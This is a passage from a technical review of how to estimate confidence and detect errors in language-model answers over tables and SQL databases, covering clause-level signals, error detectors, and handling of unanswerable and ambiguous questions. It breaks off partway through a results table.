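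S(a) would not work as a confidence score for deciding which answers to show. The formula divides by the best values for the same question, so an answer that leads on all three terms always scores 1, whether its chains had a confidence of 0.9 or 0.3. The raw values of c would be a better starting point, but they average over different kinds of token. Ye, Wang and colleagues found in *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* that tokens copied from the table, such as cell values and headers, have a different distribution of uncertainty from the rest of the reasoning.

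### Scoring the reasoning steps

Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, tested whether a second model can find the best answer by checking each step of the reasoning. Such checkers, called process reward models, have worked well in mathematics. In the most effective version, GenPRM, the checker comments on each step, writes and runs Python code to test it, and gives it a score. The system then returns the answer whose steps have the highest average score.

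A small Qwen model wrote eight solutions for each question. The table compares the share of correct answers after selection on the two datasets the training questions came from and on two others, CRT and SciTab.

| Selection method | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.9% | 88.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% |
| GenPRM, 7 billion parameters | 66.1% | 90.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
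| GenPRM, 32 billion parameters | 68.9% | 92.4% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Untrained judge, 32 billion parameters | 67.9% | 91.5% | 55.5% | 64.6% |
| Best possible selection | 82.5% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 88.4% |

On the familiar datasets, both checkers beat the majority vote. On the others, the smaller checker did worse than the vote and the larger did about as well. An untrained judge of the same size as the larger checker came within about one percentage point of it on every dataset.

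The checkers were good at judging steps. On 1,916 steps that people had marked, the larger GenPRM was right 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. But solutions with higher average scores weren't reliably more likely to have the right answer. In one example, a model was asked how many racing teams had at least three drivers. It counted the drivers of all six teams correctly, listed the five teams that qualified and then answered "4". Seven of its eight steps were fine, so the average was high. In another, a model read the wrong rows of a table of opinion polls but still picked the right poll.

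Tang and colleagues explain that the steps of a table question often don't depend on one another, whereas in mathematics one wrong step usually makes the later steps wrong. Giving more weight to the last steps, where the racing answer went wrong, raised accuracy by 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points across the four datasets. Running code helped most with counting and looking up specific cells. The researchers examined 60 steps on which GenPRM gave different verdicts with and without code, and the version with code was right on 43. Some of its errors came from confusion over whether the header counts as the first row.

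### Confident errors in financial reports

Questions about financial reports usually require a model to find a few numbers in a table and compute a change or a ratio. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) asked two models whether they were confident in such answers. The weaker model was right 69.8% of the time when it was confident and 37.9% when it wasn't. For the stronger model, the figures were 75.0% and 54.5%, and it was confident in 88.9% of its answers. These rates imply AUROCs of about 0.62 for the weaker model and 0.55 for the stronger one, so confidence again separated right answers from wrong ones less well for the more accurate model.

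Checking whether sampled answers agree leaves a large share of financial errors undetected. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answer about 6,100 FinQA questions. Wang then sampled eight more answers to every question that a model had got wrong and to 1,500 that it had got right, and weighted the results to represent the full set. When all eight matched the original answer, that answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. These unanimous answers all get the same top agreement score, so the score can't be used to rank them.

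Wang instead used the models' internal representations to predict whether an answer was right. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Wang averaged these lists over the answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and trained a logistic regression, called a probe, on the averages. Among the unanimous answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best of the token probabilities and self-checks. The probes' advantage was largest for answers with the wrong sign and for those in which the model had read the right numbers but applied the wrong operation.

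Part of the probes' success comes from surface features of the text, since a probe on a randomly initialized model still reached 0.625. The probes are also specific to the kind of question. Moving one between FinQA and TAT-QA, another financial dataset, lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, so a developer would need labelled answers from the target task. The developer would also need access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't provide.

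For a company that can meet those conditions, the gain is moderate. Reviewers checking 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers would catch 45% of all errors if they used the probe to choose the most doubtful answers, 37% if they used the self-check, and 20% if they chose at random.

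## Scoring the clauses and syntax-tree nodes of a query

A single score for a whole query can't show which part of it is doubtful. The incorrect ward B query, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits WHERE ward = 'B'`, uses the right table and the right condition, and only its `SELECT` clause is wrong. A parser can split any query into clauses like these. It can also break the query down further into an abstract syntax tree, whose nodes are the individual operations, columns and values:

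```
Select
├── Count
│   └── *
├── From
│   └── Table: visits
└── Where
    └── =
        ├── Column: ward
        └── Value: 'B'
```

The tree of the correct query differs only under `Count`, where `DISTINCT patient_id` replaces the `*`.

Ban, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAPER* that SQL is best judged clause by clause. Judging the whole query gives a nearly correct query the same verdict as a badly wrong one, while a single token, such as a comma or an alias, rarely amounts to a decision.

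### Sub-clause frequencies

A system can score each clause by the share of sampled queries that contain it. Of the 20 ward B samples in the earlier agreement example, 12 count distinct patients, 6 count visits, and 2 count visits without filtering by ward.

| Query | `SELECT` | `FROM` | `WHERE` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct patients on ward B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Visits to ward B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
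| Visits to any ward | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last query has no `WHERE` clause. Two of the 20 samples also lack one, so the missing clause has a frequency of 0.10.

Liu and colleagues introduced these sub-clause frequencies in their 2025 paper on calibration. They generate ten queries by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of 95%. They generate another ten by beam search, which extends the 20 most probable partial queries in parallel. The system returns the one of these 20 queries with the highest total probability.

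It then compares nine parts of that query with the same parts of the samples: `DISTINCT`, `SELECT`, `FROM`, `ON`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `HAVING`, `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`. Because some queries combine two `SELECT` statements with `UNION`, `INTERSECT` or `EXCEPT`, there are nine frequencies for each statement and one for the operator, or 19 in all. Their product is the 20th signal. Each of the two sampling methods gives 20 signals, and the query's token probability brings the total to 41.

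Multivariate Platt scaling combines the signals into one score, much as Voss combined stated confidence with features of the table:

```
new score = sigmoid(w0 + w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + ... + wm × sm)
```

Here s1 to sm are the signals. Suppose w0 is −4 and the three ward B clauses have weights of 3 (`SELECT`), 1 (`FROM`) and 2 (`WHERE`). The query for distinct patients scores sigmoid(−4 + 1.8 + 1 + 1.8) = 0.65. The query for visits to ward B scores 0.50, and the one without a ward scores 0.17.

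More signals require more labelled data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of examples should be roughly the square of the number of signals, or about 1,700 for 41 signals. They had only about 1,000 for each benchmark, but the scores still improved on separate test questions.

In one example from Spider, the model selected `shipment_id` instead of `invoice_number`, the column in the reference query. Only 15% of the samples contained that incorrect `SELECT` clause. Another question asked for receipts that include both cake and cookies, and the model matched the customer number on each receipt with the product number of an item. Platt scaling of the token probability gave this incorrect query a confidence of 0.61, and adding the clause signals lowered it to 0.15.

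### How much the clause signals add

The tests used T5 3B, a model from 2021 fine-tuned on Spider, and two Llama 3.1 models from 2024.

| Model and benchmark | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, with clauses | AUROC, raw or Platt | AUROC, with clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, Spider | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.720 | 0.779 |
| Llama 8B, Spider | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| Llama 8B, BIRD | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
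| Llama 70B, BIRD | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.717 |

Ordinary Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error but couldn't change the ranking. The clause signals improved both.

For Llama 70B, Liu and colleagues examined the 10% of answers whose confidence rose most when they added the clause signals, and the 10% whose confidence fell most. Platt scaling alone had given both groups an average confidence of about 0.51. Adding the signals raised the first group's average to 0.75 and lowered the second's to 0.26. Both averages moved closer to the groups' actual accuracy, which was 77% for the first and 36% for the second.

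But the baseline used no extra samples, so these tests can't separate the benefits of splitting queries into clauses from those of sampling. A comparison with the largest execution class among the same 20 queries would help separate them.

The results also show that models need to be rescaled before their calibration can be compared fairly. T5 and Llama 8B were both right on about 74% of the Spider questions, but T5's raw ECE was less than half of Llama's. After Platt scaling, Llama's ECE was lower, and with the clause signals the two were almost equal. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme had found a link between query difficulty and calibration in raw probabilities, but no consistent link remained after rescaling.

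Comparing Brier scores between models that differ in accuracy requires a further adjustment. With the clause signals, Llama 8B had a better Brier score on BIRD than Llama 70B, 0.195 against 0.214. Using each model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have given scores of 0.230 and 0.249, so the clause signals improved on this baseline by 0.035 for both models.

### The cost of 20 samples

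Generating the samples for about 2,500 BIRD questions took Llama 8B four hours on one GPU, or roughly six seconds per question. Llama 70B took 18 hours on eight GPUs, or more than three GPU-minutes per question, although the researchers note that they didn't need all eight.

Using nucleus samples alone avoids much of this computation, since drawing ten took 50% to 70% less GPU time than one beam search. For the Llama models, this gave an AUROC within 0.005 of the full method, but for T5 the AUROC was 0.723 from nucleus samples and 0.780 from beam search.

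### Equivalent queries with different clauses

Sub-clause frequencies depend on how a query is written, so they treat equivalent queries as disagreement. Suppose that six of the 12 correct ward B samples use the subquery version instead, which starts with `SELECT COUNT(*)` and has the ward condition inside its `FROM` clause. The frequencies then change, and so do the scores under the same weights:

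| Query | `SELECT` | `FROM` | `WHERE` | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct patients, without a subquery | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Visits to ward B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The incorrect query now scores higher than the correct one because it shares its `SELECT` clause with the subquery version. All 12 correct samples would still fall in one execution class, so a system that can run its queries could use that class's share of the samples as an additional signal.

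### Marking nodes right or wrong

In *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, Hasson and Guo (2025) train a classifier to estimate the probability that each node of the syntax tree is wrong. Their method works at a finer level than clauses and doesn't draw extra samples.

Each node's training label comes from comparing the generated query's syntax tree with the reference query's, starting at the top. If two nodes and everything below them match, the procedure marks the whole branch correct. Otherwise, it marks the generated node wrong and compares each of its children with each child of the reference node. Matching ignores the choice of alias and treats `a > b` and `b < a` as the same.

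Two further steps remove undeserved marks:

- `SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `HAVING`, `=` and `!=` count as correct if only the nodes below them differ.
- Any other marked node counts as correct if an equivalent branch occurs anywhere in the reference tree.

An earlier method compared whole branches, so one wrong column made every node above it count as wrong too. The two steps limit this spread. Hasson and Guo checked the procedure on 13 small cases, and five failed without the last step.

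But the last step can also clear real errors. Suppose that a model writes this query, which returns 0:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM visits WHERE patient_id = 'B';
```

The `WHERE` clause should use the column `ward` instead of `patient_id`. But `patient_id` also occurs in the `SELECT` clause of the reference query, so the last step counts it as correct, and no node in the query stays marked as wrong.

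Errors of omission also leave no incorrect node to flag. `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) FROM visits` returns 3, the number of patients across both wards, but every node in it also appears in the reference query. Hasson and Guo deliberately exclude omissions because a probability has to belong to a node that exists. Sub-clause frequencies can reveal a missing clause if other samples include it. *ErrorLLM* (2026) instead trains a model to detect named types of error, including a missing table.

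Conversely, nodes in a correct query can be marked because the query differs from the reference. The subquery version of the ward B query would have several marked nodes, although it returns the right number. Multiple reference queries would reduce this problem, but BIRD supplies only one per question.

### Predicting errors from 72 features

The classifier receives 72 features of each node and never sees the reference query. The features include:

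- the type of the node, its depth in the tree and the type of its parent
- whether a table or column name exists in the schema, and whether it could refer to more than one column
- how many letters separate an unknown name from the closest valid one
- whether a comparison mixes data types, such as a number and a string
- whether a query combines a total with an ungrouped column

The program LightGBM turns these features into a probability. It builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The paper describes no features that use the user's question. The classifier can detect a misspelt column, but `COUNT(*)` has the same features whether the manager asked about visits or patients.

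Hasson and Guo tested the classifier on BIRD queries from OmniSQL-7B, an open model from 2025. In one test, the training and test queries came from the same 11 databases. In the others, they tested on queries from three databases not used in training, and trained the classifier either on BIRD's remaining databases or on 67,901 queries for 453 synthetic databases. The table gives AUROC, with the average log-probability of the node's tokens as the baseline.

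| Node type | Share wrong | Same databases | Baseline | New databases, BIRD training | New databases, synthetic training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 0.765 | 0.491 | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.485 |
| Identifier | 9.7% | 0.639 | 0.514 | 0.504 | 0.561 | 0.486 |
| Column | 8.3% | 0.569 | 0.493 | 0.455 | 0.517 | 0.468 |
| Literal value | 10.4% | 0.696 | 0.424 | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.512 |
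| Table | 4.7% | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.528 | 0.469 |
| Table alias | 6.6% | 0.615 | 0.542 | 0.514 | 0.677 | 0.425 |

The AUROC for all nodes together is higher than for any listed type, which is possible because some types are wrong more often than others. The five listed types make up 72% of all nodes and are wrong at most 10.4% of the time, which implies that about 24% of the remaining nodes are wrong. A classifier can therefore get a good overall AUROC partly by learning which types tend to be wrong, but this is little help to a reviewer trying to find which of six columns is wrong. For columns, the AUROC was only 0.569 on familiar databases and 0.455 (worse than guessing) on new ones.

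Training on the synthetic queries gave a lower overall AUROC on new databases than training on BIRD, but it did better on four of the five listed types. The synthetic set, which is larger and more varied, may be the better choice for checking the names in a query on an unfamiliar database.

The baseline is also easy to beat. It doesn't include the SQL-aware token weighting that helped Maleki and colleagues, and it ranked nodes no better than chance. Hasson and Guo call their probabilities calibrated but report only AUROC, so their results don't show whether 20% of the nodes with a score of 0.2 are wrong.

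### A detector that works with any parser

Training a separate model to find errors in SQL is an older idea. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, built a detector that reads only the question and the query, so it works with any text-to-SQL system. It builds on CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code. Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, add the structure of the question and of the SQL syntax tree. The detector outputs one score for the whole query.

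To get realistic mistakes for the detector's training data, the researchers split Spider's training databases in half, trained a text-to-SQL system on each half and collected its errors on the other. A detector trained on errors from databases used to train the system did worse, with an AUROC of 0.838 instead of 0.869.

| System that wrote the SQL | Its own probability | Variation under dropout | Detector, text only | Detector with graphs |
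|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 0.670 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.817 |
| RESDSQL | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| NatSQL | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.865 | 0.869 |

The table gives AUROC on Spider. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and a score that varies a lot across ten runs with dropout suggests uncertainty. The graphs barely changed the AUROC, but with them the detector caught 5 to 11 percentage points more of the incorrect queries at the chosen thresholds.

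With the detector, SmBoP could answer 520 of 989 questions at 95% precision, compared with 295 using dropout. Detectors trained on one system's errors also worked on the others, although on SmBoP they did slightly worse than SmBoP's own dropout score.

The detector didn't use the schema, because adding table and column names made it worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that it didn't need them because Spider's questions often mention columns by name. Company databases with abbreviated column names would probably be harder.

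### Checks for particular faults

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLens*, combine 14 checks, each of which looks for one kind of fault and reports the clause responsible. Nine use the database and five use a language model. One of their examples asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The generated query returned 0 instead of 26, and it had several faults:

- It searched for "jesenik" in lower case, which matched no rows.
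- It searched for the gender "Female", although the database stores "F".
- It joined client numbers to account numbers, which the schema doesn't link.

With the two values corrected, the query would still have returned 23 because of the join. A user who saw only a single low score for the whole query would not have known that it had more than one error.

The checks differ widely in reliability. The table shows how six of them performed on BIRD queries that three text-to-SQL systems wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each cell lists precision (the share of flagged queries that are wrong), then recall (the share of wrong queries that the check flags).

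| Check | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL | CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is empty, or has a column of only zeros or missing values | 99.7% / 37.0% | 100% / 6.7% | 98.5% / 13.3% |
| No row meets one of the conditions | 96.1% / 46.8% | 75.8% / 7.8% | 81.3% / 10.6% |
| Join uses columns that the schema doesn't link | 100% / 0.1% | 92.9% / 2.2% | 100% / 0.4% |
| Query joins more tables than it needs | 73.9% / 15.6% | 62.2% / 10.2% | 55.1% / 8.8% |
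| Value also occurs in a column that fits the question better | 66.2% / 5.9% | 58.5% / 5.2% | 38.9% / 5.7% |
| Claude judges the query wrong | 86.7% / 43.0% | 65.3% / 7.8% | 50.3% / 15.7% |
| Share of all queries that are wrong | 60% | 40% | 32% |

A check's precision is hard to interpret without the error rate over all queries, shown in the last row. For CHESS, 38.9% of the queries with an ambiguous value were wrong, only slightly more than the 32% of all its queries that were wrong. An unnecessary join often leaves the result correct, which explains many of the false alarms from the check for such joins. The most precise checks miss most errors, especially those of the more accurate systems. The incorrect ward B query would pass all nine database checks because it returns a plausible number, has no joins and uses a value that occurs in only one column.

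SQLens has no labels showing which queries are correct, so it combines these votes using weak supervision, which estimates how reliable each check is from how the checks agree and disagree. It then uses these estimates to produce approximate labels and trains a final classifier on them.

At its chosen threshold, SQLens found 45% to 76% of the incorrect queries, compared with 8% to 43% for a yes-or-no self-check. It ranked queries better than Claude's stated probability on only one of the four sets, the queries from DIN-SQL, where its AUROC was 0.815 against 0.730. On the other three sets, the stated probability was ahead by 0.003 to 0.023. The stated probability found few errors because the test flagged a query only when Claude's confidence was 0.5 or lower, which was rare. A better threshold would probably have closed much of the gap in errors found.

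Knowing the type of fault helps a model repair a query. Gong and colleagues took queries generated with a basic prompt and had Claude fix the faults reported by SQLens one at a time, which corrected 66 queries and broke 16. When Claude debugged the queries without these reports, it corrected 22 and broke 21. The checks and repeated repairs take time, so the researchers intend SQLens for debugging in the background rather than for live answers.

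### Finding the faulty clause

A database's error message can point to the wrong clause. In an example from *EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026), the message named a column in `ORDER BY`, but the mistake was an earlier `JOIN` to a table without that column. When a query runs but returns the wrong result, the paper's method executes it one clause at a time and records how each clause changes the rows and columns. It attributes the error to the clauses whose changes resemble the difference between the final result and the correct one. This avoids comparing the text of queries, but it requires the correct result, so it's useful for training models but not for scoring new answers.

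Ban and colleagues trained a model to find the faulty clause without seeing the correct query. To make training examples, they replaced the earliest clause that differed from the reference query with the reference's version. They also damaged correct queries and kept the changes that altered the result. The model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, ranked the faulty clause first in 84.5% of incorrect queries, compared with 25.9% for a random choice. A model trained only on whether whole queries were right also scored 25.9%, so those labels did not help it locate errors.

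The specialized training may not be necessary. The original Qwen3.5-9B scored 82.8% when prompted to debug the query. The labels are also uncertain, because a repaired query had to run but did not have to return the right answer. A clause that differs from the reference without being wrong could be labeled as the fault.

All of these test queries were wrong, so the results don't show how often the model would mark a clause in a correct query as faulty. A reviewer would still need a reliable score for the whole query to decide when to look for a faulty clause.

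## Unanswerable and ambiguous questions

There are three reasons to doubt an answer from a database. The model may have made a mistake, such as joining the wrong tables. The database may lack the information needed. For example, the `visits` table records when patients arrived but not when they left, so it can't be used to count how many left ward B in March. Or the question may have more than one valid interpretation.

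The question "How many patients were on ward B?" can fall into the third group. A manager planning beds may use "patients" to mean stays, and would then want the answer 3 instead of 2. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) lists the choice between unique patients and all records among the common ambiguities in questions about health data.

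A wrong query needs correcting, a question the data can't answer needs a refusal, and an ambiguous question needs a clarifying question. An ordinary confidence score doesn't distinguish these cases, and it can miss ambiguity. Suppose that half of all managers mean people and half mean stays, but a model always counts people. All 20 sampled queries return 2 and the model writes `DISTINCT` with a probability near 1, so the score is close to 1 for an answer that suits only half of the managers. If the model instead counted people in ten samples and stays in the other ten, its agreement score would be 0.5, which better reflects the split among managers. Most benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they accept only one reading of an ambiguous question.

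### Questions the database can't answer

To build the hospital benchmark *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a South Korean university hospital what they would ask a voice assistant that had access to patient records. The 222 respondents submitted 1,742 questions, which the researchers turned into 230 templates. Of these, 56 have no answer in the database, such as questions about a drug's side effects or a patient's next appointment. Unanswerable questions make up a third of the validation and test sets and do not appear in the training set. The researchers removed wording from the templates that could point to several tables or columns, and annotators decided when a query needed `DISTINCT`. Because these ambiguities were resolved in advance, EHRSQL does not test whether a model notices them.

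Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, wrote unanswerable questions of five types for four datasets, including EHRSQL and Spider. These examples are for a Spider database about orchestras:

| Why there is no answer | Example |
|---|---|
| The missing column resembles an existing one | What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows? |
| The missing column would fit the database | Which orchestra has the most members? |
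| The missing column belongs to another subject | What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own? |
| SQL can't do the task | Identify the three features that most influence attendance |
| The question needs outside knowledge | What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra? |

Half of the test questions in TrustSQL are unanswerable. The benchmark leaves out ambiguous questions, because resolving them takes a conversation with the user.

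### The Reliability Score

TrustSQL scores each question as follows and reports the average as a percentage:

```
+1   correct answer to an answerable question
+1   refusal of an unanswerable question
 0   refusal of an answerable question
−λ   wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question
```

The penalty λ is the number of correct responses that one mistake cancels out. It also implies how confident a system should be before it answers. Suppose that four systems receive the same ten questions, two of them unanswerable:

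| System | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Needless refusals | Mistakes | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 70% | −230% |
| Cautious, one mistake | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 70% | −30% |
| Cautious, no mistakes | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

With λ = 10, a high score can come almost entirely from refusals. Refusing every question in TrustSQL scores 50%, and none of the tested systems, built on T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, beat that by more than 1.4 percentage points on any dataset. The best system on flight questions scored 51.4% but correctly answered only 9.0% of the answerable ones. The Reliability Score is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage.

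### The 2024 shared task and ProbGate

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used this score. Eight teams finished the competition, which had a test set of 1,167 questions about hospital records, 233 of them unanswerable.

| Team | How the system decided to abstain | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
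| LG AI Research and KAIST | Model trained with machine-labelled unanswerable questions | 88.2% | 81.3% |
| PromptMind | Three models had to agree | 82.6% | 74.9% |
| ProbGate | Low token probabilities, then a test run | 81.9% | 74.2% |
| KU-DMIS | Sampled queries had to agree | 72.1% | 59.2% |
| AIRI NLP | Question classifier, then a test run | 68.9% | 44.0% |
| LTRC-IIITH | Question classifier, token probabilities, test run | 66.8% | 43.7% |
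| Saama Technologies | Question classifiers, then ChatGPT as judge | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| Project PRIMUS | Prompt only | 14.1% | −713.4% |
| Baseline | Refuse everything | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The difference between the last two columns gives the number of mistakes, which was eight for the winning system. No team had a positive score in the strictest setting, where λ equals the number of questions and a single mistake makes the score negative.

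Kim, Han and Kim (2024) describe the third-placed system in *ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on only the 4,674 answerable questions, so it wrote a query for every test question. ProbGate then averaged the ten lowest log-probabilities among the query's tokens, excluding SQL keywords. `DISTINCT` counts as a keyword, so a low probability for it doesn't lower the score.

The team rejected the queries with the lowest averages. With λ = 10, rejecting 450 of them raised the score from −191.3% to 66.6%. Also rejecting queries that failed to run raised it to 72.1%, and lowering the number rejected by ProbGate to 425 gave the final 74.2%. The published scores imply what the first of these steps removed:

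| Type of case | Total | Rejected by ProbGate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question | 233 | 225 (97%) |
| Answerable question, wrong query | 76 | 69 (91%) |
| Answerable question, correct query | 858 | 156 (18%) |

Unanswerable questions were only slightly easier to catch than wrong queries. These results are probably optimistic, because the team used test-set scores to choose how many queries to reject. The method also depended on fine-tuning, because without it the token probabilities for answerable and unanswerable questions overlapped too much to tell the two apart.

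### Why unanswerable questions can look easy

Somov and Tutubalina (2025) found that an entropy-based filter was better at detecting irrelevant questions than incorrect queries. A possible explanation is that a model asked for phone numbers that the database doesn't store has no obvious column to choose, so it may spread its probability over several poor ones. When a model misreads an answerable question, there is often still an obvious query to write, and the model may write it confidently.

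The wording of a benchmark's questions can make unanswerable ones even easier to detect. In *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "phone" appeared in 21 unanswerable questions and no answerable ones in a validation set from the original EHRSQL, while "department" appeared in 39 unanswerable questions and 1 answerable one. They combined a filter for such words and phrases with the model's score for its best query, and measured F1, which combines the precision and recall of correct answers.

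| Method | F1, original test set | F1, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Model's score | 22.3 | 60.0 |
| Both | 93.2 | 62.1 |

For the new test set, Yang and colleagues moved most of the questions with telltale words out of the validation set so that a filter could not learn those words there, and the filter then added almost nothing. In a later test of monitors for SQL agents, a baseline that used only the question reached an AUROC of 0.955 on EHRSQL, which suggests that the wording of questions still reveals a lot.

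The 22.3 is also low because Yang and colleagues chose thresholds that kept precision above 99% on the validation set. Some queries for unanswerable questions had high confidence, so the threshold that excluded them also excluded most correct answers, and recall fell to 12.5%. The original EHRSQL study had no such precision requirement, and its entropy filter rejected about a third of the questions to match the known share of unanswerable ones. It reached an F1 of 89.9 on the same patient database, but 11% of the answers it let through were wrong. Token probabilities can therefore filter out most unanswerable questions without losing many correct answers, but a threshold strict enough to remove the last few rejects far more of them.

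The shared task's organizers added questions from TrustSQL to make unanswerable questions harder to detect. Kim and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5 classifier to recognize such questions. On the task's development set, it scored 27.9% with λ = 10, while ProbGate scored 75.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute the classifier's low score to differences between its training questions and the new ones.

Unanswerable questions are hardest to detect when the missing information resembles something in the schema. For a question about attendance capacity, a system in TrustSQL wrote `SELECT avg(attendance) FROM show`, which returned 1326.4. GPT-4o checked the question beforehand and the query afterwards, and missed the problem both times. Detecting unanswerable questions therefore overlaps with detecting wrong queries.

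*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such small mismatches in a model's internal activations, much as Wang used probes to look for errors in financial answers. *Query Carefully* (2025) instead gives Llama 3.3 70B explicit rules and examples for when not to answer. Its 80 no-answer questions about a cancer database include several types of ambiguity. Refusing an ambiguous question is safe, but the user could get an answer by choosing one interpretation.

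### Whether models consider a second reading

In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) built AmbiQT, a set of just over 3,000 questions that each have two correct SQL queries. They altered Spider's schemas, for example by replacing a column with two whose names fit the question equally well. The table shows how often a model's top five outputs included both correct queries.

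| Source of ambiguity | ChatGPT | Codex | T5 3B, beam search | T5 3B, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column names | 22.7% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| Table names | 37.3% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 7.1% |
| Whether to join tables | 15.6% | 43.8% | 27.8% | 1.7% |
| Stored or computed totals | 8.9% | 24.7% | 15.8% | 3.0% |

If a question has two correct queries and a model picks one of them at random with equal probability, five samples will include both 94% of the time. T5's samples included both at most 7.1% of the time, though they included at least one for roughly half to four-fifths of the questions. Its token probabilities strongly favoured one option, so an agreement score would have shown little of the ambiguity. A wider beam search mostly added cosmetic variants of the same query.

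Newer models do better, especially if a prompt makes them look for another reading. In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AMBROSIA, a benchmark with 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous test questions. One ambiguous question contains the phrase "$150 wellness programs and day spas". The answer has two rows if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the programs.

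When asked to list the possible queries, Claude found every correct result for 59.0% of the questions. The researchers' own method, AIR, uses one prompt to get the most likely reading and another to get a different one. The system runs both queries and keeps both readings only if the results differ. AIR raised the share to 75.8%, so Claude could often find a reading it had left out before. AIR also returned more results than the benchmark accepts for 33.0% of the questions, and took about 40 seconds per question.

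AIR prompts the model for two confidence scores, but only the second was useful. The first is the model's confidence that its initial reading of the question is the only reasonable one. Changing the threshold for this score moved each measure by at most about three percentage points, perhaps because the prompt instructs the model to commit to one reading and not discuss others. The second score is the model's confidence in the alternative reading. Raising its threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased precision from 0.705 to 0.759, while recall fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. It may therefore be better to ask a model how plausible a specific alternative is than whether a question is ambiguous.

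### Separating ambiguity from instability

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's method, CLUES, tries to measure ambiguity and model error separately. A model first writes several readings of the question in words. It then generates three queries for each reading, and the system runs them and turns the results into sentences. For ward B, the answers might follow either of these patterns:

| Reading | Ambiguous question | Unstable model |
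|---|---|---|
| Count people | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Count stays | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 4 |

In the first pattern, the answers differ only between readings, so the user should choose a reading. In the second, they also differ within each reading, so a person should review the query. An entropy score over all six answers doesn't separate variation between readings from variation within them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the similarity of every pair of readings and every pair of answers from 0 to 1. The ratings form two matrices, W_II for readings and W_RR for answers. A third matrix, W_IR, records which reading produced each answer, and W_RI is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. CLUES calculates the entropy of a similarity matrix W as follows, where D is a diagonal matrix of W's row sums:

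```
L = D − W
K = exp(−τL)
ρ = K / trace(K)
entropy = −trace(ρ log ρ)
```

The entropy is near 0 when all the items are alike. A larger τ smooths over more of the differences between them. Applied to W_II, the formula gives the ambiguity score, and applied to W_RR, it gives the ordinary entropy of the answers. For the instability score, CLUES first removes the similarity among answers that the readings explain:

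```
S = W_RR − W_RI (W_II + 0.001 I)^(−1) W_IR
```

This expression, called a Schur complement, also gives the variance that remains in one set of normally distributed variables once another set is known. CLUES sets any negative eigenvalues of S to zero and computes the entropy of the result. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi also tried subtracting the ambiguity score from the entropy of the whole system, but in the clinical test the subtraction gave impossible negative values in 60% of cases.

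They tested the scores with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two tests used 300 general-knowledge questions each, with readings from the benchmarks. The clinical tests used 109 questions about a large US health database. The researchers prepared the readings for one clinical test using the reference queries, while in the other the system generated them itself, as it would in real use. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failures.

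| Test | Entropy of answers | Instability score |
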